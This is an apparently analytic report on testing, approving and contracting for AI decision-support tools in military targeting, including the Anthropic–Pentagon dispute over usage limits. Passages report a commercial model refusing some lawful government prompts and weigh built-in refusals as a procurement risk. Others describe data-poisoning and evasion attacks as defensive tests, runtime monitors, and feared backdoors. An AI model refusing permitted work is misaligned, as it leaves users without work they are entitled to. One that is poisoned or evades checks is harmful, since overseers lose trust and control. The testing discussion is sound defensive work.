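The two figures come from separate claims, so this calculation is only an illustration. No source documents 20 people reviewing 1,000 recommendations in an hour, and the "decisions" may not all be strikes. The real review time could also be shorter. If two people had to check each recommendation, each person would have 36 seconds to do so. If only five of the 20 were reviewers, each recommendation would get 18 seconds.

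The brigade caps each officer at 20 entries an hour, so reviewing 1,000 entries an hour would take 50 officers. If one entry in 20 is wrong and the officers catch 90 percent of the errors, as the trial requires, they would still approve five wrong entries an hour.

The pace on the opening day in Iran was much slower than the goal. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 reviewers working around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each. Central Command's staffing was surely different, and Albergotti's sources say that fixed sites such as the Minab compound usually come from lists compiled over decades. But this estimate suggests that more time per target might not have saved the school. A reviewer could have spent half an hour on the entry without seeing the analyst's 2019 note.

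### Compared with what?

Unaided people also make many mistakes. In DASH-3, more than half of their plans failed the Air Force's standard, and at Minab human analysts apparently produced the wrong record. Delays can also get people killed. If officers take 20 minutes to confirm a launcher, it may fire before they finish. It would be wrong to reject a tool because its reviewers miss some errors if officers without it would miss more.

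People sometimes do better than the system, though. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, according to Defense Department data. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time. The models have probably improved since then. Neither figure measures how well soldiers and software perform together, which is what a headquarters needs to know.

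A fair comparison would randomly assign officers to judge the same scenes with or without the tool. Evaluators would also score the tool alone, to find out whether its reviewers improve on it. They would need to know what each vehicle was, and count civilian vehicles wrongly approved, military ones missed and the time taken. Some sessions should include tired officers, failed sensors and outdated records.

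The result should include total errors as well as error rates. Suppose officers alone approve 100 targets a week and 5 percent are wrong, while officers with the tool approve 1,000 and 2 percent are wrong. The tool cuts the error rate by more than half, but wrongful strikes rise from five to 20 a week. Commanders and lawyers would have to judge whether the extra 885 correct strikes justify the extra 15 wrong ones, because no experiment can determine that.

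Such a trial is practical. Evaluators would need roughly 1,150 civilian vehicles in each group to tell a 4 percent rate of wrongful approvals from a 2 percent rate. At 20 entries an hour, officers would spend nearly 60 hours reviewing each group. Evaluators would need more vehicles if a few officers made most of the mistakes. An army could use archived footage from an earlier campaign if someone has since established what was in the vehicles.

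## How is a decision-support system tested and approved, and when must that be repeated?

No organisation appears to issue a single certificate that clears a military AI system for use. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard in November 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry does not publish a list of compliant systems, because it judges compliance by how a system does a task rather than by which task it does. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a guide to testing during development, mentions "task-based certifications", which suggests clearing a system for one task at a time. If a supplier advertises a product as certified, the brigade should find out who certified it, which version they examined and for what task.

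In place of a certificate, the brigade would collect several approvals for its ranking tool:

| Approval | What it establishes | Who usually gives it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The product meets the contract's requirements | The buyer's project team | Whether those were the right requirements |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the risk of accidental harm is tolerable | The official who owns the risk | Harm from uses the argument did not consider |
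| Security authorisation | The software may run on military networks | A network-security official | Whether its rankings are any good |
| Legal review | The state can use the system lawfully, and within what limits | Military lawyers | Whether officers will keep to the limits |
| Senior policy review | The government accepts this use of AI | Senior officials or ministers | Technical faults missing from their briefing |

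The number of approvals depends on the country and the product. The American senior review would not cover the brigade's tool. In Britain, the ethical risk rating determines how senior the approver must be. For an autonomous weapon that needs the American senior review, the Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

The people who give these approvals will mostly rely on the results of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) rather than run their own tests. A badly designed trial can therefore weaken all five approvals.

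### Conditions, data and laboratory trials

Verification checks that a decision-support tool meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. A tool could pass verification by ranking vehicles exactly as specified, but fail validation because the commander needed to know which vehicles could reach a certain bridge by nightfall.

Directive 3000.09 sets test requirements for weapon systems only. The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) would be more useful to an American brigade because it covers AI-enabled systems in general. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the brigade's detector does.

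Testing starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the brigade, this might be drone video from below 3,000 metres, in daylight, between April and October, over farmland and villages. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a project team to define these conditions, explain them to operators and risk owners, and set performance targets for them. The team must then show that the system meets the targets, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the system replaces human work, the team may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the people who did that work. The brigade could use this argument only if somebody had measured how often its analysts mistake a lorry for a launcher.

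Evaluators then need images that were not used to develop the model. British teams must keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for its developers to check progress, and one for a separate team to verify the result. The American manual also tells testers to withhold an independent set from the developers. Without one, even an honest supplier could keep adjusting a model until it did well on one collection of images.

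The brigade should put all the images from a flight, and preferably all those of an individual vehicle, in the same set, either training or test. Video typically contains 25 or more frames a second, so a random split would put almost identical pictures of the same lorry in both sets. The brigade will also need new test footage regularly, because once it has shown the supplier which images the tool got wrong, those images are no longer a fair test.

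Computer-generated images can fill gaps, for example if nobody has film of a rare launcher in snow. But the British ministry warns that a model can respond to different features than a person does. Simulated launchers might look convincing to an officer but all have slightly sharper edges than real ones, and the detector could learn to identify launchers by those edges.

In the laboratory, evaluators run the model on this data without officers taking part. British teams must show how the model performs across its whole design domain, including at the boundaries, and that it behaves safely outside that domain. The brigade's evaluators might try footage from dusk and from 3,200 metres, then feed the tool a thermal image or a video with the wrong date.

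The American manual lists several techniques for finding faults. Fuzz testing sends software random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Combinatorial testing looks for failures that appear only when certain conditions occur together. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two sensors make 24 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones can include every pair of conditions, such as snow with the thermal sensor. Testing only those 12 could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

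A model may also perform worse on the hardware a headquarters has. Under the manual, testers should consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform, and British teams must analyse any difference between the test system and the final one. If the supplier tested the model in a data centre but the brigade uses a smaller version on a computer in a vehicle, the smaller version needs its own test.

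### Officers, attackers and monitoring in use

Laboratory scores don't cover the officers who will use the tool, so the brigade measures their performance in its trial of 200 entries with 30 planted errors. The Department of Defense wants testers to examine more than error rates, including whether users can predict and interpret what a system does, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. To test whether they notice, an evaluator could secretly freeze the drone feed halfway through a session and time how long the officers took to spot it. In Britain, teams must involve users in testing, including tests of software updates and retrained models.

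Evaluators also have to attack the tool. The American manual requires live-fire testing, which includes tests of how well a system survives attack, to cover data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the data used to build the model. The brigade could test its defences by adding 50 mislabelled images to a copy of the training data and seeing whether the supplier's checks found them. In evasion, the adversary deceives the finished model. A few soldiers could attempt this over a weekend with netting and plywood. Evaluators should report these results separately from those of the ordinary trials, because an enemy who finds a disguise that works will keep using it.

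The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse both kinds of attack, as well as threats to the supply chain, and to tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains.

Once the tool is in service, British teams must monitor its performance and check that conditions still match the design domain. The American manual calls for timely detection of data drift (a change in the data a model receives) and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 also requires officials to verify an AI capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

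Performance in the field is hard to measure because the brigade often never learns what a vehicle really was. It can still watch for some warning signs without knowing this. If the tool marks 3 percent of vehicles as unidentified in October and 11 percent after the first snow, the conditions it operates in have probably changed. The brigade could also send a scout or a second drone to check 20 randomly chosen entries a week, including some that officers rejected.

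The Department of Defense lists "runtime assurance" among its methods for autonomous systems. This generally means separate software that monitors a system and restricts it when it leaves safe bounds. In the brigade's case, the software could suspend nominations as soon as the unidentified share passed 8 percent.

### What 300 clean trials prove

The old version of Directive 3000.09 required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Under the 2023 version, testing and training must "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no number of trials can rule out a failure, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

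Suppose the brigade treats the nomination of a marked ambulance as a critical failure. Evaluators show the tool 300 ambulances and it nominates none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

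If a tool completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. A tool that nominated one ambulance in 100 as a target would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through those trials without a failure. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 0.1 percent, evaluators would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, and the brigade would need to extend the test to roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 percent.

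Whether a 1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on how often drones film ambulances. If they do so 500 times a month, the tool would put about five ambulances on the target list every month, and the officers would have to catch every error.

The officers' trial is even less precise. If they reject 27 of the 30 planted errors, their measured success rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73 to 98 percent. The brigade would need several hundred planted errors to narrow that range to a few percentage points either side of the measured rate.

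These calculations also require independent trials that resemble real use. If the 300 pictures show only 30 ambulances, ten times each, and the tool gives the same answer for every picture of the same ambulance, the brigade has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. If the evaluators used 300 different ambulances but photographed only 30 of them in snow, the bound for snow is again about 10 percent, and another 3,000 pictures from summer would not lower it.

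Conditions in the field also change after the trial. Medics may start using unmarked vans, or the enemy may begin to carry ammunition under a red cross. The evaluators may also have labelled some vehicles wrongly and so missed failures. For these reasons, "less than 1 percent" is a poor way to report the result. The brigade's commander would learn more from "no failures with 300 different ambulances, in daylight, without snow, using version 4.2".

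### When a new version cancels old evidence

The version number matters because retraining a detector can change millions of its internal values, and engineers usually cannot tell from those values how the model's behavior will change. The Department of Defense notes that even repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models.

Suppose an update raises the number of test vehicles a tool identifies correctly from 940 to 960 out of 1,000. The update might have corrected 45 mistakes and introduced 25 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve ambulances, the tool has become more dangerous even though its overall accuracy has improved.

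After an update, British teams must test old behaviours as well as new ones. One aim is to rule out "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires appropriate testing of later changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The tests must use automated tools whenever feasible. The brigade cannot automate the officers' trial, but it could easily automate some of the other testing by running both versions on the same archived footage overnight and listing every vehicle that only the old version identified correctly.

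AI now also writes some of the updates. Under the September instruction, Pentagon developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. According to MeriTalk, for proprietary software developers may use only AI services that have formal cybersecurity approval and let officials audit their use.

The rules are vaguer about when a change requires new approval. An autonomous weapon that has passed the American senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so "substantially" that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive also requires a legal review when the department modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Allenhöfer argues in her Lieber Institute article that states should renew a weapons review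 once a system's functions change beyond "a certain threshold". She wants contracts to oblige suppliers to cooperate with repeated reviews and make any resulting changes. Neither the directive nor the article defines its threshold, and under the American test manual, program managers set the criteria for new operational tests after fielding.

The brigade could write its own triggers into the contract:

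| Change | What the brigade repeats |
|---|---|
| New screen layout | Officers' trial |
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | Automated comparison with the old version, security check |
| Retrained detector | Laboratory trials, attacks and officers' trial; lawyers see the results |
| New vehicle type, region or season | The same tests in the new conditions, plus a new legal review |
| Link to the artillery's fire control | All tests and approvals, including any senior policy review |

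A supplier could still change the tool a great deal through ten small updates, none of which crosses a threshold. To catch this, the brigade should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last fully tested one.

### Thirty days for a new commercial model

The 30-day deadline for new commercial models in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum leaves little time for testing and approval. The deadline mainly concerns products such as language models, which the brigade might use to summarise scouts' reports, rather than a detector trained on military footage.

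The brigade could test a new language model in 30 days if it had prepared everything in advance. The automated tests and the officers' trial might take a week, but security officials and lawyers also need time. If the model failed in the second week, the supplier would have about two weeks to correct it, and the brigade would have to start again. A supplier that released a new model every two months could keep the brigade's testers busy for half the year.

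The 2024 test manual would not help much with the models that have the shortest deadline, because as issued it does not apply to generative AI. The Department of Defense said it would extend the manual when test procedures for such models matured.

One way to meet the deadline and still test properly is to let staff use the new model for routine drafting within 30 days, while the targeting officers keep the old one until its replacement has passed their trial. The contract would have to guarantee that the old version stays available, because commercial providers regularly retire their models.

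### Who checks the supplier's figures?

All this testing requires skilled people, computing power and footage that a ministry may not want to share. Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the obstacles to buying military AI, along with hype that can obscure what products do.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI developed within or for the ministry. The UK's AI Model Arena is meant to help the ministry compare suppliers' models on common tests, but there is little public evidence of how it has affected purchases.

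In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the central US office for independent testing, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, from about 94 people to 46. The office wrote the 2024 manual and oversees the operational testing of major programs. Hegseth said that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still have their own test agencies, and a tool as small as the brigade's might never have reached the central office. But the cuts leave fewer people to write the missing procedures for generative AI.

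According to the manual, American testers should use the contract to seek extensive access, including to the training and validation data, the trained model and enough detail about the training method to evaluate the developer's own results. A start-up that builds a detector for one army might agree, but a large language-model company probably would not, because these are its most valuable secrets. The brigade would then have to test the model without that access.

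The argument for faster approval is strongest where officials repeat work that somebody has already done. Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems prohibits the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. It also tells officials to use other organisations' test results and to give interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. A commander whose base is under attack by drones should not have to wait while the Army repeats a test that the Navy ran last month. (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the secretary reissued the memo in November.)

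Shared test results are more useful for some approvals than for others. Another service's finding that the brigade's software does not leak data should hold on a similar network, but its accuracy figures for the detector are of little use for villages in snow if it ran the tests in a desert.

Independent testing matters because a supplier has many legitimate ways to make a product look good. It chooses the footage, decides what counts as an error and can stop adjusting the model when the score is highest. The brigade should therefore run at least two tests itself, one on footage the supplier has never seen and one with its own officers. It doesn't need to repeat everything the supplier did.

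An interim approval could make those tests quicker to start. For the first 60 days, the tool could produce its list while analysts searched the same video by hand, and the targeting officers would use only the analysts' list. The brigade would then have two months of comparisons from its own area without having fired at anything because of the tool. Interim approvals easily become permanent when everyone is busy, so the tool should stop producing nominations on day 61 unless somebody has read the results and signed a full approval.

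## Who sets the limits on use, the military or the supplier?

Suppliers can place conditions on the buyer too. Suppose the brigade's tool uses a commercial language model to summarise scouts' reports, and the licence forbids using the model "to select targets". The targeting officer reads the summaries before approving a strike. The brigade would say the officer selected the target, but the supplier could reply that the model helped to select it.

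### How a supplier can restrict a model

The simplest restriction is a licence or acceptable-use policy in which the customer promises not to use the product for certain purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a policy that allowed US military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the military used the model.

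Suppliers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, cites court records of other refusals, some involving threat assessments and intercepted material that described violence. A headquarters handles such material every day. If the brigade's model silently skipped a scout's report about wounded civilians in a barn, the officer might approve a strike on the barn. The screen should therefore show every refusal and link to the original report.

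Hosting a model gives a supplier more control over its use than licensing it does. A company that runs the model on its own servers can usually monitor requests, block some of them or cut the customer off. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude Gov model after delivering it. To change anything, it must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department of Defense test before approving. But Anthropic still decides how to train the replacement, and a customer who wants the newest model has to accept whatever refusals it has learned.

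### What the buyer can ask for in return

A buyer can use the contract to limit each of these powers. Richard Tall, Hans-Christian Mehrens and Emily Evans of the law firm Faegre Drinker recommend a business continuity clause, fail-safes, a human override, access to data logs, and audit rights that extend down the supply chain. They would also widen the usual promise to comply with the law to cover international law and specific rules of engagement. A supplier can promise that its software will allow officers to obey those rules, though not that they will do so.

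For the brigade's language model, the terms might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Problem | What the supplier must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade cannot check a claim | Let the brigade and its chosen evaluators test every version | The brigade withholds payment |
| A new version behaves differently | Give 60 days' notice, list all changes, including new refusals, and keep the old version running | The brigade stays on the old version at no extra cost |
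| The model refuses a lawful task | Show and log the refusal, and correct it within five working days | The price falls, and repeated failures allow termination |
| The supplier withdraws | Keep the service going for 180 days and hand over the logs in a readable format | The supplier pays the extra cost of a replacement |
| A subcontractor causes the fault | Pass the same duties down to every subcontractor | The main supplier answers for it |

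The continuity period should depend on how long a replacement would take. If the brigade needs 60 days to choose another model, 45 to test it and 45 to get it approved, a supplier that gives 90 days' notice leaves it without a model for two months.

Liability is harder to settle. Software licences commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid, which could be trivial compared with the harm from a strike on a bus. The brigade could ask for a much higher cap for failures within the supplier's control, such as delivering a model that differs from the tested version. The brigade should accept liability for its own failures, such as putting one officer on a shift planned for two. No contract can transfer the state's responsibility under IHL to a company.

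In the United States, a supplier may also have a defence against victims who sue. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The brigade's detailed specification could therefore help protect its supplier, though the supplier would have good reason to disclose that its detector confuses cranes with launchers. It is less clear how the defence would apply to a commercial language model that the government did not specify.

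### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force throughout, and nobody in the department had yet described them as a security risk.

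In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

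Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department. He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a December meeting, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get them. A commander could hardly wait for the company's answer during an attack. Michael described the requirement to call as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy.

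In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

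Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but added that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely and reliably do. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

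The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The one in California challenged the designation he had made under a 2010 procurement law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misapplied the statute.

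For other buyers, the evidence about the technology matters most. Michael had warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models after deployment. Lin also noted that the department could choose any vendor it liked, and she objected to what it had done beyond choosing another one.

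The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", whether or not an adversary, may manipulate a product. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

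On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing authorised national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought that what mattered in law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory issue updates. The judges also cited past refusals, even though Anthropic had resolved them.

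Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The disagreement between the judges could easily affect the brigade's supplier. Suppose the supplier trained its model never to label a person as a target and said so in its brochure. Under the majority's reasoning, officials could perhaps treat the refusal as a supply-chain risk if they thought the contract entitled them to that use. Under Henderson's, they could reject the product but not blacklist the company for a limit it had honestly disclosed. The majority's approach also gives suppliers a reason to disclose fewer of their models' limits, even though buyers need to know about more of them.

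The designation covers the Defense Department's work, including work by its contractors, but not the rest of the federal government. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.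 They also pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

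### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement permits all lawful purposes and leaves the company in control of its safety measures. It also said the department would not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

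This last condition sounds like Anthropic's limit, but it depends on rules that the government can change. If the new version of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered requires less human control, OpenAI's condition will weaken too. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost, and outsiders can't test the safety layer on classified systems.

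Neither company's condition would clearly cover the brigade's tool, because an officer approves every nomination. According to Military Times, Maven used Claude to help rank targets in Iran, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare did not prevent that. Michael described Anthropic's terms as much broader, telling CNBC on 20 November that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management would probably cover most of command and control. But the court record shows only two limits still in dispute by early 2026, so Michael may have been describing restrictions that Anthropic had already agreed to drop.

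### NSPM-11 and the supplier's off switch

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, requires national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may do so for default, in which case the company may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for work already done. The Vanguard USA notes that the "unbiased AI" terms also provide for termination for default.

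The clause on disabling systems makes sense for C2, because a company should not be able to switch off a headquarters' map over an unpaid invoice or a disagreement about a war. But the wording covers more than off switches. A supplier that hosts a model can always stop the service, so the clause would push agencies towards running their own copies. It might also cover built-in refusals, since a model that refuses a task has, in a sense, prevented its own use for that task. Suppliers will need to see the final contract language to know whether it does.

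The clause could also remove a useful safeguard. If the supplier discovers that version 4.3 labels ambulances as launchers, it may no longer be able to withdraw that version from the brigade's computers. The contract should therefore require the supplier to warn a named duty officer within an hour, and that officer must have the authority to stop nominations.

### The case for each side

Hegseth's position rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. A company also knows little about a particular operation. If each supplier enforced its own rules, a commander using software from five companies would have to plan around five policies, any of which could change with a new chief executive.

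Anthropic's position rests on both reliability and values. On reliability, a developer has seen how its model fails and may judge that the model is not good enough for a certain use. Manufacturers often set limits like this, such as a helicopter's maximum load, without being accused of taking over military command. On values, Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because it could harm democracy, and improving the model would not remove that objection.

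Decision support is a hard case for Hegseth's position because the law sets few limits on it. If the brigade's commander raised the cap from 20 entries an hour to 60, officers would have one minute for each entry instead of three. "Any lawful use" might well permit the change, and the supplier could not object under the contract. In practice, the department's own policies would set the limit. Elected government would still be in control, but mostly through officials whose choices the public never sees.

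Anthropic's position doesn't solve this problem either. A ban on autonomous warfare does not apply if an officer clicks "approve" 60 times an hour, however little the officer reads. The company could not have enforced a stricter rule, because it couldn't see how the department used Claude. A developer may also know its model well but nothing about the brigade's sensors, staffing or enemy. Both sides would learn more about the tool's reliability from the brigade's trial with planted errors than from the developer's general experience.

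The two sides could settle much of their disagreement about reliability with evidence. The contract could bar the use of the model to nominate people as targets until it has passed an agreed test on the brigade's own data, with independent evaluators. The government would still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the supplier would have to disclose every failure it knew about. No test can settle an objection based on values, but in that case the supplier can decline to sell and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to make such a switch easier by helping to remove Claude from the department's systems.

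### Britain: negotiate the boundary

Britain does not appear to have a public equivalent of Hegseth's rule that every military AI contract must permit any lawful use. JSP 936 sets duties for the ministry's own teams, which leaves suppliers' restrictions on use largely to negotiation. *AI in defence*, an article by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional decision-support tool called Raven Assist to show how such a negotiation can go wrong.

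In the story, a defence organisation urgently buys Raven Assist to sort sensor data and help analysts identify threats. The supplier's terms prohibit using it to select or guide lethal force, require audit logs, and let the supplier suspend the service after a breach. At first the users keep to analysis and training. Then a contractor feeds the tool's output into another system, and the supplier learns that this output was one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The defence organisation says that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the tool well away from such decisions.

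Hogan Lovells conclude that the restriction "no lethal targeting" is clear in the abstract but hard to apply inside a larger system. They advise suppliers to back the restrictions that matter most with technical controls, such as permissions and approval routes. Such controls would work better than a licence term, but they give the supplier more of the power that worries defence ministries. They are easier to accept if the ministry operates them and the supplier can check that they exist.

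The brigade could avoid much of the argument by defining the permitted uses by which systems the tool may connect to. Its contract might let the tool send output to the targeting officer's screen but not to the artillery's fire-control system, and name the people on each side who must discuss any new connection. JSP 936 already requires a team to reconsider human involvement when the context of use changes, so a new connection could trigger both that review and the discussion with the supplier. The ministry would keep the logs because it will not want to show a company its target lists. A security-cleared auditor could check them and tell the supplier whether the brigade had kept to the agreement.

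The right to suspend the service also needs limits. The contract might let the supplier block a disputed new connection at once but require 180 days' notice before it ends uses already agreed. Otherwise, a dispute about one drone flight could leave analysts without the tool they use to protect their own troops.

Both sides should settle these points before the contract award, because public procurement rules often restrict later changes to a contract. If the brigade expects to link the tool to its artillery within three years, it should say so in the tender so that a supplier that objects can decline to bid. The AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, lets suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks. This may expose some disagreements early, but a demonstration can't show which system a contractor will connect to the tool a year later.

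## Can the requirements be met in contested operations?

The brigade's specification assumes that drone video keeps arriving, that officers have about three minutes for each entry, and that someone can call the battery to cancel a strike. In contested operations, where an adversary jams, deceives, hacks or attacks the systems a force relies on, any of these assumptions can fail without warning. Some armies plan to cause such failures. For example, Goussac and Boulanin describe a Chinese strategy of attacking weak points in American systems, including satellite and internet links.

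### What an adversary can disrupt

Jamming mainly makes it harder to meet the requirement for up-to-date information. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reports that jammers in Ukraine block satellite navigation, control channels and data transmission. A drone may therefore lose its position fix, its link to the operator or both. If the brigade loses its video, the tool can still meet the rule that an officer must see the newest image before approving a strike, but that image may be 25 minutes old. A lorry moving at 40 km/h covers nearly 7 kilometres in ten minutes. Jamming also makes it harder to stop a strike, because nobody can withdraw an order by radio when the link to the battery is jammed.

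The requirement for time to review is hard to meet when decisions are due in seconds. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation from pressure induced by a command. Their example of inherent pressure is nuclear early warning, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Their example of induced pressure comes from press reports from Gaza, where an unnamed source said that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they generated. The brigade's cap of 20 entries an hour protects officers from a commander who wants more targets, but it doesn't give them more time to respond to an enemy launcher.

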